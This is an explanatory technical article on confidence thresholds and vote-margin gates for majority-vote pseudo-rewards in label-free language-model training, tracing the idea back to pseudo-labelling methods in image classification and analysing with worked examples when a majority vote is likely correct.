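# Confidence thresholds and vote-margin gates for pseudo-rewards in language model training

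## Training a model on its own majority answer

Confidence thresholds and vote-margin gates are rules for training a language model on questions without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. A gate restricts that reward to questions where the answers agree clearly, or where the model assigned high probability to the words it chose. Gates are meant to keep the model from learning its own mistakes, but researchers disagree about how well they do this. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions, so it may not carry over to larger models or other subjects.

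The method grew out of reinforcement learning with an answer key, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A well-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model reasoned in writing and then stated a final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the key. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each. The researchers rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not grade the reasoning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

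But someone has to write and check answer keys, and for new or very hard questions there may be none. Majority voting was already available as a substitute. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 answers to each question and kept the most frequent one. They argued that many lines of reasoning lead to a right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to end at the same wrong answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% without changing the model.

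*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority vote over a model's own answers as a training signal. The name stands for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, because the model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the correct answers.

### One training step

The program draws a batch of questions and samples a group of rollouts for each, a rollout being one complete answer with its reasoning. It extracts the final answer from every rollout and counts. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Each rollout then earns a pseudo-reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. For $N$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to one question, with $a(y)$ for the final answer in rollout $y$:

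$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a(y_i)=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[a(y_i)=\hat a].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Replacing $\hat a$ with the true answer gives the ordinary reward for a correct answer and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged.

A raw reward does not yet determine how strongly to reinforce a rollout. TTRL usually leaves that to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

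$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

On question A, 28 of 32 rollouts give one answer and 4 give another. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each of the 28 gets an advantage of about 0.38 and each of the 4 gets about −2.65. Because the advantages sum to zero, training pushes each of the few minority rollouts down harder than it pushes each majority rollout up.

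The program then changes the model's parameters $\theta$, roughly in the direction

$$\sum_{q}\sum_{i}A_{q,i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{q,i}\mid x_q),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes rollout $y$ in reply to question $x$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points towards parameters that make the rollout more likely, and the advantage sets how far to go and whether to go forwards or backwards. Every token of a rollout (a word or piece of a word) shares the same advantage, so the reasoning gains or loses probability along with the answer. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by moving these probabilities. At the next step the changed model produces new rollouts and a new vote, which means that the labels shift as training goes on.

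Advantages are relative, so the size of the majority matters even when the label is right. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) documents in training runs that weak majorities produce large positive advantages and nearly unanimous ones leave little signal. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for the vote and trained on 32 of them to save computing time. The examples here use the same 32 rollouts for voting and training.

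### Measuring agreement and confidence

On a second question, B, the leading answer gets 12 votes and the runner-up gets 7, with the other 13 rollouts scattered over many answers. On a third, C, the leading answer gets 9 votes and the runner-up gets 8, with the other 15 scattered.

If $n_a$ of $N$ rollouts give answer $a$, its vote share is $p_a=n_a/N$. Unless stated otherwise, "vote share" means the share of the most common answer, $p_{(1)}$. The vote margin is the difference between the shares of the two most common answers, $m=p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$.

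| Question | Leader | Runner-up | Scattered | Vote share | Vote margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 28 | 4 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| B | 12 | 7 | 13 | 0.375 | 0.156 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 15 | 0.281 | 0.031 |

TTRL gives each of the three questions a pseudo-label, the most common answer among its rollouts, and rewards the rollouts that match it. The choice of label for question C is close to random, since it would have changed if a single rollout had switched from the most common answer to the runner-up.

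Another family of measures ignores the final answers and looks at the writing. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every entry $v$ in its vocabulary, and entropy measures how widely those probabilities spread. With $h_t$ for the entropy at token $t$ and $\bar h$ for the average over a rollout of $T$ tokens:

$$h_t=-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \bar h=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t.$$

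If two tokens have a probability of one half each, the entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms). If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. Low entropy therefore means high token-level confidence. A more direct formula for confidence takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote:

$$c(y)=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

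A model can have high token-level confidence in every line of a solution and still reach an answer that no other rollout reproduces. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by $c(y)$ in 2022, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% without the weights. The values of $c(y)$ were similar across rollouts, so they concluded that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its incorrect ones very well. This result comes from one old model that had not gone through the kind of training discussed here, but it is a reason not to assume that token-level confidence and agreement between rollouts are interchangeable.

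A gate multiplies the pseudo-reward by an indicator. For thresholds $\tau_s$ on the vote share and $\tau_m$ on the margin,

$$\tilde r_i=g\,r_i,\qquad g=\mathbf 1\big[p_{(1)}\ge\tau_s\ \text{and}\ m>\tau_m\big].$$

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, build their method around a condition of this form. A confidence gate puts a condition such as $\bar h\le\tau_h$ in its place, and it can act on single rollouts as well as on whole questions. When a gate closes on a question, every rollout's reward is 0. All the rewards then equal the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is 0 too, and the question drops out of the update. (The standard deviation is also 0 in that case; implementations such as the one in *SelectTTRL* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by it.)

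Two numbers describe what a gate does across a set of $Q$ questions. Coverage is the fraction of questions that pass. Label precision is the fraction of the passing pseudo-labels that are correct, where $a^*_q$ is the true answer to question $q$:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1Q\sum_q g_q,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\sum_q g_q\,\mathbf 1[\hat a_q=a^*_q]}{\sum_q g_q}.$$

Label noise is one minus precision. Suppose the leaders on A and B are right and the leader on C is wrong. With no gate, coverage is 1 and precision is two thirds. A threshold of 0.3 on the vote share removes C, which raises precision to 1 and lowers coverage to two thirds. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also removes B, which loses a correct label without improving precision. If instead the leader on A is wrong and the leaders on B and C are right, the same two thresholds lower precision from two thirds to one half and then to zero.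 Much of the dispute over gates is about how often real questions resemble this second case. Someone training without an answer key can compute coverage from the votes but cannot compute precision, which requires the true answers.

### The results of 2025, and the flaw

Zuo and colleagues published TTRL at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and its results prompted the question of gates. Their main test case, the open 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on AIME 2024. It also rose from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition problems. The largest model they trained, with 32 billion parameters, rose from 7.9% to 24.0% on AIME. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B slipped from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a Mistral model fell from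 0.8% to zero on AIME.

A model trained on its own majority answers can become more accurate than those answers were at the start. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC, single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels changing during training. As the model improves, its majority answers become more accurate, and training on them improves it further. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model also came close to a comparison run trained on the true answers to the same test questions.

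Some of the improvement is probably less impressive than it looks. When the smaller model was trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its initial accuracy was lower on the easiest problems (25.9%) than on the middle level (36.3%), which is hard to explain by weak mathematical ability. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens before training, under a limit of 3,072, and 624 afterwards. Accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest. A good part of the gain on the easiest problems may have come from learning to finish responses within the limit.

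TTRL works to some extent even when most of the labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose that on question C the leader is wrong and 3 of the scattered rollouts have the right answer. The 9 rollouts behind the leader wrongly earn 1, and the 3 correct ones wrongly earn 0. The remaining 20 are wrong and correctly earn 0. So 20 of 32 rewards are accurate under a false label, and this number rises as the leader's share shrinks. However, reward accuracy somewhat overstates the quality of the training signal because it counts these zeros, while every positive reward on the question still goes to a wrong answer.

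When the majority answer is right, the vote and the answer key produce identical rewards, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, so the two kinds of training differ only on questions where the majority is wrong. On those questions, the update makes the most popular wrong answer more likely, which increases its share of the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this loop can leave the model stuck on the wrong answer, and reports that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder. Outside mathematics, the vote can be a poor guide from the start. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting did harm on 56.6% of the GPQA-Diamond problems for one small model and on 65.7% for another.

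*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a majority can be wrong. The first is that the sample may have misrepresented the model, as could easily happen with 9 votes against 8, and more rollouts would correct this. The second is that the population mode, the answer the model would give most often if sampled without limit, may itself be wrong. More rollouts would then only confirm the error, which can't be detected from the votes alone. A gate on vote share or margin can catch a sampling error on question C, but it will accept the 28 rollouts on question A even if they are wrong.

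There are four main positions on what to do about this. Yan and colleagues favour strict gating, giving a positive reward only when the majority is large and well ahead of the runner-up. *RESTRAIN* (2025) argues for graded weighting, in which each answer's weight grows with its vote share, so that a correct minority answer keeps some influence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, distrust strong agreement because they saw models in majority-vote training converge on one final answer for whole batches of different questions. Wilson and colleagues hold that most wrong labels do little damage, because their errors pull the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel across a batch.

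## Where the thresholds come from: pseudo-labels in image classification

Confidence thresholds came before label-free training of language models. Researchers in image classification developed the rules in this section between 2017 and 2023 for semi-supervised learning, which means training a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In a typical experiment, they take CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as birds, cats and planes, and hide all but a few dozen or a few hundred of the labels. The classifier, a neural network, assigns a probability to each class for every unlabelled picture, and the most probable class becomes the picture's pseudo-label.

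### Confirmation bias

A classifier that trains on its own wrong labels can become surer of them. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, called this confirmation bias. They described a model that acts as its own teacher by generating targets for unlabelled images and then learning to match them. If training gives those targets too much weight, matching earlier predictions matters more than classifying the labelled images correctly, and the model stops learning anything new. To improve the targets, they generated them with a running average of the network's past parameters, which tends to be more accurate than the latest version.

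In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) defined confirmation bias more narrowly, as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. They gave a network 500 true labels from CIFAR-10 and had it label the remaining images, with no confidence threshold. Its error rate was 52.44%, and its confidence in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training. A network trained only on the 500 labelled images, in a slightly different set-up, had an error rate of about 44%, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good.

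Arazo and colleagues relied mainly on mixup rather than a threshold. Mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels, which discourages extremely confident predictions. With 500 labels among some 50,000 images, it lowered the error from 52.44% to 32.10%. At that ratio, a batch of 100 contains about one labelled image, so they also required at least 16 per batch. This lowered the error from 52.44% to 35.08% without mixup, and from 32.10% to 13.68% with it. The problem was much milder with 4,000 true labels, where the error was 11.40% with neither remedy and 6.90% with both. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise reports that confirmation bias gets worse as true labels get scarcer, and that more accurate pseudo-labels early in training improve the final result.

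### FixMatch and the 0.95 threshold

The best-known threshold comes from *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). Each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. *FixMatch* makes two altered copies of every unlabelled image $u$. The weak copy $\alpha(u)$ is only flipped or shifted a little, while the strong copy $\mathcal A(u)$ is heavily distorted, for example by rotation or changes of colour, and has a patch removed. The network classifies the weak copy. If it gives a class a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the network trains to predict it for the strong copy. Otherwise the image is not used for training at that step.

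Let $q_b$ be the class probabilities for the weak copy of image $b$, $\hat q_b$ the most probable class, and $n$ the number of unlabelled images in the batch. The loss on unlabelled images is

$$\ell_u=\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\max(q_b)\ge\tau]\,\big(-\log p(\hat q_b\mid\mathcal A(u_b))\big),\qquad \tau=0.95.$$

The program adds this to the ordinary loss on the labelled images, with equal weight. Early in training, few predictions reach 0.95, so the true labels dominate and the pseudo-labels come in gradually.

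The strong copy matters as much as the threshold. If the network gives a class 95% on the weak copy, training on that same copy changes the network little, because the loss is only $-\log 0.95\approx 0.05$. If the network gives the class 40% on the strong copy, the loss is 0.92. When Sohn and colleagues trained on weak copies instead of strong ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to random guessing among ten classes. The full method reached 94.93% on CIFAR-10 with 250 true labels and 88.61% with 40.

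Sohn and colleagues varied the threshold in runs with 250 labels to measure its effect. The last two columns describe the pseudo-labels at the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error, % | Images kept (coverage), % | Kept labels that are wrong (label noise), % |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 6.40 | 100.00 | 6.39 |
| 0.50 | 5.87 | 100.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.75 | 5.09 | 99.82 | 5.35 |
| 0.85 | 5.12 | 99.31 | 4.32 |
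| 0.90 | 4.90 | 99.21 | 3.85 |
| 0.95 | 4.84 | 98.13 | 3.47 |
| 0.97 | 5.00 | 96.35 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 5.05 | 92.14 | 2.06 |

(Sohn and colleagues call the fraction kept the "mask rate". Their text describes it as the number of examples masked out, but their formula counts the ones that pass.)

A threshold of 0.25 let every image through by the end, so the first row is close to a run without a gate. Compared with that run, a threshold of 0.95 reduced the test error by about a quarter while excluding less than 2% of the images. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Raising the threshold above 0.95 made the labels cleaner but did not reduce the error further. Between 0.95 and 0.99, wrong labels fell from 3.4% to 1.9% of all unlabelled images, while correct labels in use fell from 94.7% to 90.2%, so the higher threshold removed about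 three correct labels for every wrong one.

The table covers a single choice of 250 labelled images, and results for this method varied by about 0.3 points between such choices, so the differences among thresholds from 0.90 upwards are too small to rank them. The coverage figures come from the end of training, when the network had high confidence on nearly every image, so they don't show how few images a strict threshold accepts earlier. Sohn and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 for ImageNet, a larger and harder collection.

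The harm from a strict threshold is easier to see when labels are very scarce. In *Barely-Supervised Learning*, Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2022) ran FixMatch on STL-10, a collection of more detailed photographs, with four labelled images for each of the ten classes. Accuracy fell from 35.8% at a threshold of 0.95 to 33.9% at 0.98 and 28.4% at 0.995. The first drop is well within the variation between runs (about 4.5 points), so the evidence that 0.98 hurts is weak. But with eight labelled images per class, average accuracy also fell at each step, from 48.1% to 47.4% and then 46.3%.

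Lucas and colleagues explain this as a dilemma. A low threshold admits mistakes, which then spread to similar images, while a high one can leave most images without a label, so that training stalls. Some threshold avoids both problems on easy images, but there may be no such threshold for hard images with few labels. Their own method also learned from the rejected images, by training the network to assign two altered copies of the same image to the same cluster, which requires no label. With this method, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 increased accuracy from 61.8% to 64.2%, and 0.995 gave 64.1%. High thresholds seem to have hurt FixMatch mainly because it learned nothing from the rejected images.

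### Thresholds that adapt

One number for every class and every stage of training is a crude rule. A network may learn to recognise cars long before cats, and a threshold of 0.95 will then admit thousands of cars and hardly any cats. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, gave each class its own threshold. They count how many unlabelled images the network currently places in class $c$ with a confidence above 0.95, and call this count $\sigma_t(c)$ at step $t$. Dividing by the largest count gives a score between 0 and 1, which sets the threshold:

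$$\beta_t(c)=\frac{\sigma_t(c)}{\max_{c'}\sigma_t(c')},\qquad \tau_t(c)=0.95\cdot\frac{\beta_t(c)}{2-\beta_t(c)}.$$

If 4,000 cars and 2,000 cats have passed, and cars are the leading class, the threshold for cars is 0.95. The score for cats is 0.5, so their threshold is about 0.32. The function $x/(2-x)$ keeps thresholds low while a class is hard and raises them faster as it catches up.

Early in training, the counts are too small to be reliable. While most images have yet to pass 0.95, the method divides each class's count by the number of images that have not passed instead of by the largest count. This pushes every threshold towards zero, so nearly all images are used. FlexMatch worked well on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, although such low thresholds seem to invite confirmation bias. After 200,000 steps it had reached 94.29% accuracy and FixMatch only 56.35%, because FixMatch still had not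 learned roughly half of the classes properly. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, the error fell from 46.42% with FixMatch to 39.94% with FlexMatch.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the same change raised the error with 1,000 labels from 1.96% to 6.72%. Some digits are rarer than others, so their counts stay below the highest one, however well the network has learned them. Zhang and colleagues think the thresholds for these digits stayed low and let in wrong labels throughout training. The counts measure how well the network has learned a class only if the classes are about equally common.

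FlexMatch still starts from a fixed 0.95. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, removed that constant too, and gave a small model to show why a threshold should move. Suppose there are two classes and each image is a single number $x$. The dividing line between the classes is at $m$, and the network's confidence that $x$ belongs to the upper class is $1/(1+e^{-k(x-m)})$, where $k$ grows as the network becomes surer of itself. An image then passes the threshold $\tau$ if

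$$|x-m|>\frac1k\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For $\tau=0.95$ the logarithm is about 2.94. When $k=1$, an image must be at least 2.94 units from the dividing line to pass, but when $k=10$, a distance of 0.29 is enough. A fixed threshold is therefore strict early in training and lax later. To keep the fraction of accepted images steady, $\tau$ has to rise with $k$.

FreeMatch does this by tracking the network's average confidence. With $C$ classes, the threshold starts at $1/C$, which every image passes, and then follows a running average:

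$$\tau_t=\lambda\tau_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}\max(q_b).$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. A second running average, $\tilde p_t(c)$, tracks the probability the network gives each class across all unlabelled images. The threshold for class $c$ is $\tau_t\,\tilde p_t(c)/\max_{c'}\tilde p_t(c')$, so classes the network rarely predicts get a lower threshold.

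The benefit depended on how scarce the labels were. On STL-10 with 40 labels, FreeMatch had an error of 15.56%, compared with 29.15% for FlexMatch. Some of that gain may come from a term in FreeMatch that encourages varied predictions. When only the thresholds were compared, on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, the two methods had nearly equal errors of 4.92% and 4.97%, while a fixed threshold of 0.95 gave 7.47%. On SVHN, low early thresholds again caused problems, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had to keep the threshold between 0.90 and 0.95.

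They acknowledge that the adjustment is still limited by its reliance on the model's own predictions. If a network becomes more confident in both its right and wrong answers, its threshold rises without separating the two. Thresholds that change during language model training have the same weakness.

### Smooth weights and averaged margins

All these rules give no weight to an image just below the threshold and full weight to one just above it. In *SoftMatch*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, only four of which were labelled. FixMatch's threshold excluded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. FlexMatch used more of the pseudo-labels, but about 16% of those it used were wrong.

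SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with a weight. If $s$ is the network's top probability for an image, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are running estimates of the mean and variance of $s$ over the unlabelled images, the weight is

$$w(s)=\begin{cases}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(s-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)&\text{if } s<\mu_t,\\[2mm]1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If confidence has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, an image at 0.85 gets full weight, one at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.61, and one at 0.5 gets a weight of 0.01. FixMatch would discard all three. The average weight replaces coverage, and the weighted share of correct labels replaces label precision. If half of the images lie above the mean, the average weight cannot fall below one half, so some images always contribute to training. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both text and image classification.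 RESTRAIN similarly weights answers by vote share.

But a weight based on confidence can't catch a confident mistake. Sosea and Caragea (2023), in *MarginMatch*, found wrong labels on ImageNet that both FixMatch and FlexMatch kept using until the end of training. Their answer was to look at an image's history as well as its current score. For each class $i$ the network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, from which it derives the probabilities. The pseudo-margin of the assigned class $c$ at step $j$ is its lead over the strongest rival, and the method averages this lead over training:

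$$\mathrm{PM}^j_c=z^j_c-\max_{i\ne c}z^j_i,\qquad \mathrm{APM}^t_c=\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}\mathrm{PM}^j_c.$$

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 give a pseudo-margin of 0.69. If the network gave another class a higher probability at an earlier step, the margin at that step was negative and lowers the average. A label on which the network's predictions have gone back and forth therefore scores badly even if its current confidence is high. In practice, Sosea and Caragea give recent steps more weight because the network has changed since the oldest margins were computed.

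The cut-off for the average margin comes from deliberately mislabelled images. The program assigns 5% of the unlabelled images to a class that does not exist, so their labels are certain to be wrong, then trains on them and records their margins. Any other image must have an average margin above the 95th percentile for the mislabelled images, and must also pass FlexMatch's confidence threshold.

In one example, a picture of a bird had a background typical of plane pictures. FlexMatch accepted the label "plane" at around step 3,000 and trained on it from then on. Under MarginMatch, the average margin for "plane" never reached the cut-off, and the network eventually learned to classify the picture as a bird.

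On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, MarginMatch's error was 23.71%, against 26.96% for FlexMatch. When Sosea and Caragea averaged confidence instead of the margin over training, the error was 25.61%, so averaging over training and using the margin each seem to have reduced the error. On CIFAR-10, the choice between margin and confidence made almost no difference. MarginMatch's margins compare scores within one network over many training steps, while a vote margin compares counts of sampled answers at a single step.

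### What carries over to language models

A gate on vote share applies the same rule as FixMatch, with the share of rollouts that agree on an answer in place of the class probability. A stricter gate again keeps fewer labels, but more of those it keeps are correct. However, at most 6.4% of the kept labels in FixMatch's table were wrong at the end of training, whereas 63% of the majority answers were wrong when TTRL began training on AIME 2024. FixMatch's success with a threshold of 0.95 is therefore little evidence that the same threshold would work with labels this noisy.

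FixMatch also trained on 64 images with true labels at every step, so the loss rose whenever the network learned a false pattern that contradicted those labels. In experiments by Arazo and colleagues that already used mixup, more frequent true labels cut the error by more than half, which suggests how much they can matter. Label-free reinforcement learning has no supervised loss to counter a false majority. However, a language model has already learned a great deal of mathematics before the first vote, whereas the image classifiers started from scratch. That knowledge is often enough to make the majority right, but it does not correct the model when the majority is wrong.

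Several of these safeguards depend on a fixed set of classes. FlexMatch can count how often the network predicts "cat" because "cat" means the same thing in every image. An answer of 17 to one mathematics question is unrelated to an answer of 17 to another, so there is no class whose threshold could be lowered. Image researchers also know roughly how common each class should be, so they can penalise a network that puts everything into one class. Open-ended answers have no such list of classes and expected frequencies, but language models can collapse in a similar way. Ye and colleagues saw whole batches of questions converge on one answer.

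FixMatch takes its label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict that label on a heavily altered copy, so the model has to give the same answer when the input changes. In TTRL, the label and the rewarded rollouts all come from the same unaltered question. The rollouts differ in their reasoning, but if the question is easy to misread, they can all misread it in the same way.

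The reward also works differently from a supervised loss. With 32 rollouts, a threshold of 0.95 on the vote share would admit only questions on which at most one rollout disagreed. If none disagreed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. FixMatch can use such a strict threshold because the strongly augmented copy of an image is still hard for the network after the weakly augmented copy has become easy.

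## What a vote margin says about correctness

A gate on vote share or vote margin helps only if answers that win clearly are also more likely to be right. Whether they are depends partly on sampling luck, which a simple theorem describes. It also depends on how often and how strongly a model prefers a wrong answer, which has to be measured.

### When the right answer leads

Suppose a model gives answer $a$ to a question with probability $p(a)$, and the right answer $a^*$ is the most probable one. Its true margin $D$ is its lead over the strongest rival:

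$$D=p(a^*)-\max_{a\neq a^*}p(a).$$

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a limit on the chance that a majority vote gets such a question wrong. With $G$ rollouts and $K$ possible answers,

$$\Pr[\hat a\neq a^*]\le (K-1)\,e^{-GD^2/2}.$$

The proof starts with one wrong answer. Each rollout scores +1 if it gives the right answer, −1 if it gives that wrong answer, and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is at least $D$. The wrong answer can tie or beat the right one only if the sample's average score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent bounded numbers falls far from its expected value, shows that this happens with probability at most $e^{-GD^2/2}$. Summing over all $K-1$ wrong answers gives the bound.

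For 32 rollouts and a true margin of 0.5, the exponential is $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$, so the vote goes wrong at most 1.8% of the time with two possible answers and at most 16% of the time with ten. For a margin of 0.125, which is an average lead of 4 votes in 32, the exponential is $e^{-0.25}\approx 0.78$. The limit on the error rate is then 78% with two answers and 156% with three, which makes it almost useless.

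The bound overstates the chance of a wrong vote. With two answers, a margin of 0.125 and 33 rollouts (an odd number rules out ties), the exact chance is about 23%, which is still a lot of wrong labels for questions on which the model favours the right answer. Getting the bound below 5% with two answers takes 24 rollouts at a margin of 0.5 and 384 at a margin of 0.125.

The training program doesn't know $D$. It only sees the vote margin in its sample, which is a noisy estimate. With two answers, a true margin of 0.125 and 32 rollouts, the right answer's observed lead has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so it can easily come out at 0.3 or below zero. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, propose sampling until the leader is clearly ahead. They estimate that this takes roughly

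$$N\approx\frac{2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon$$

rollouts, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading answers and $\varepsilon$ is the risk one accepts of naming the wrong leader. Take the three example questions from the first section, and suppose that the vote shares there were the true probabilities. At a risk of 5%, question A (28 votes to 4) would need about 11 rollouts, question B (12 to 7) about 146, and question C (9 to 8) about 3,260. A sample of 32 is plenty for A and hopeless for C.

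This procedure certifies only that the leading answer is the model's own favourite, the population mode, and not that it is true.

### When a wrong answer leads

Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze majority-vote labels when the population mode may be wrong, in the simplified case of two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a rollout is right, and let $B$ equal 1 if the population mode is wrong ($\rho<\tfrac12$) and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that the vote differs from the population mode, and $U$ the probability that the vote is wrong.

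If the mode is right, the vote is wrong exactly when it misses the mode, so $U=V$. If the mode is wrong, the vote is wrong exactly when it finds the mode, so $U=1-V$. One formula covers both cases:

$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V,\qquad V\le e^{-2G(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

The bound on $V$ is the earlier bound with $K=2$, since the gap between two answers with probabilities $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ is $|2\rho-1|$. As the number of rollouts grows, $V$ shrinks exponentially and $U$ approaches $B$. Across many questions, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of questions whose population mode is wrong, which more rollouts cannot reduce.

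The exact binomial figures are symmetrical:

| Probability of the right answer | Wrong votes, 33 rollouts | Wrong votes, 101 rollouts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 12% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 98% |

Tripling the rollouts nearly removes the errors on the first kind of question and makes the majority answer almost always wrong on the second. A dataset with both kinds can therefore gain or lose accuracy as the number of samples increases. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work that found majority accuracy both rising and falling with more samples and attributed this to a mixture of easy and hard questions.

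A question with $\rho=0.9$ and one with $\rho=0.1$ produce the same pattern of vote shares, vote margins and unanimous samples, so a gate based on these measures can't separate them. Detecting a wrong mode therefore requires outside information. Wang and colleagues treat the vote share only as a sign of how stable a label would be under resampling, and their training method, PC-Dr.DPO, uses it that way. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per question, labels and accuracy were steadier with more rollouts.

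Real mathematics questions have more than two possible answers, so when the mode is wrong, a vote for another answer can also be wrong, and $1-V$ becomes a lower bound on the error. The right answer can also be the mode with far less than half of the votes if the wrong rollouts are spread across many answers. The assumption of independent rollouts is reasonable because the program samples each rollout independently once the parameters are fixed. Rollouts do share the model's misconceptions, but in this theory a shared misconception means a low $\rho$.

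### A hundred invented questions

An invented example shows what this does to a gate. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 on 40 of them, 0.6 on another 40, 0.4 on 10 and 0.1 on the last 10. The model answers each question 33 times, and the gate requires a vote share of at least 0.8, which means 27 votes. These are the expected numbers, rounded:

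| Probability of the right answer | Questions | Correct labels, no gate | Labels passing the gate | Correct labels passing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 40 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 35.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| **All** | **100** | **76.4** | **48.2** | **38.6** |

The gate reduces coverage from 100% to 48% but raises label precision only from about 76% to 80%. It excludes nearly all of the uncertain questions, but the 10 on which the model is confidently wrong pass at the same rate as the 40 on which it is confidently right. A stricter threshold doesn't improve precision. If the gate required all 33 votes, precision would still be 80%, and fewer than 2 questions would pass on average.

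In this example, the gate protects against sampling error but drops half of the questions. Sampling more rollouts would give the same protection and keep every question, but it would take more computing time. With thousands of rollouts and no gate, the vote would match the population mode on every question, and 80 of the 100 modes are right.

The result depends strongly on the last row. If the model were only mildly wrong on those 10 questions, so that 20 questions had a probability of 0.4 and none had 0.1, precision without a gate would be about 78%, about the same as before, but the gate would raise it above 99%. The value of a gate therefore depends on how consistently a model repeats its wrong answers, which the theory does not specify.

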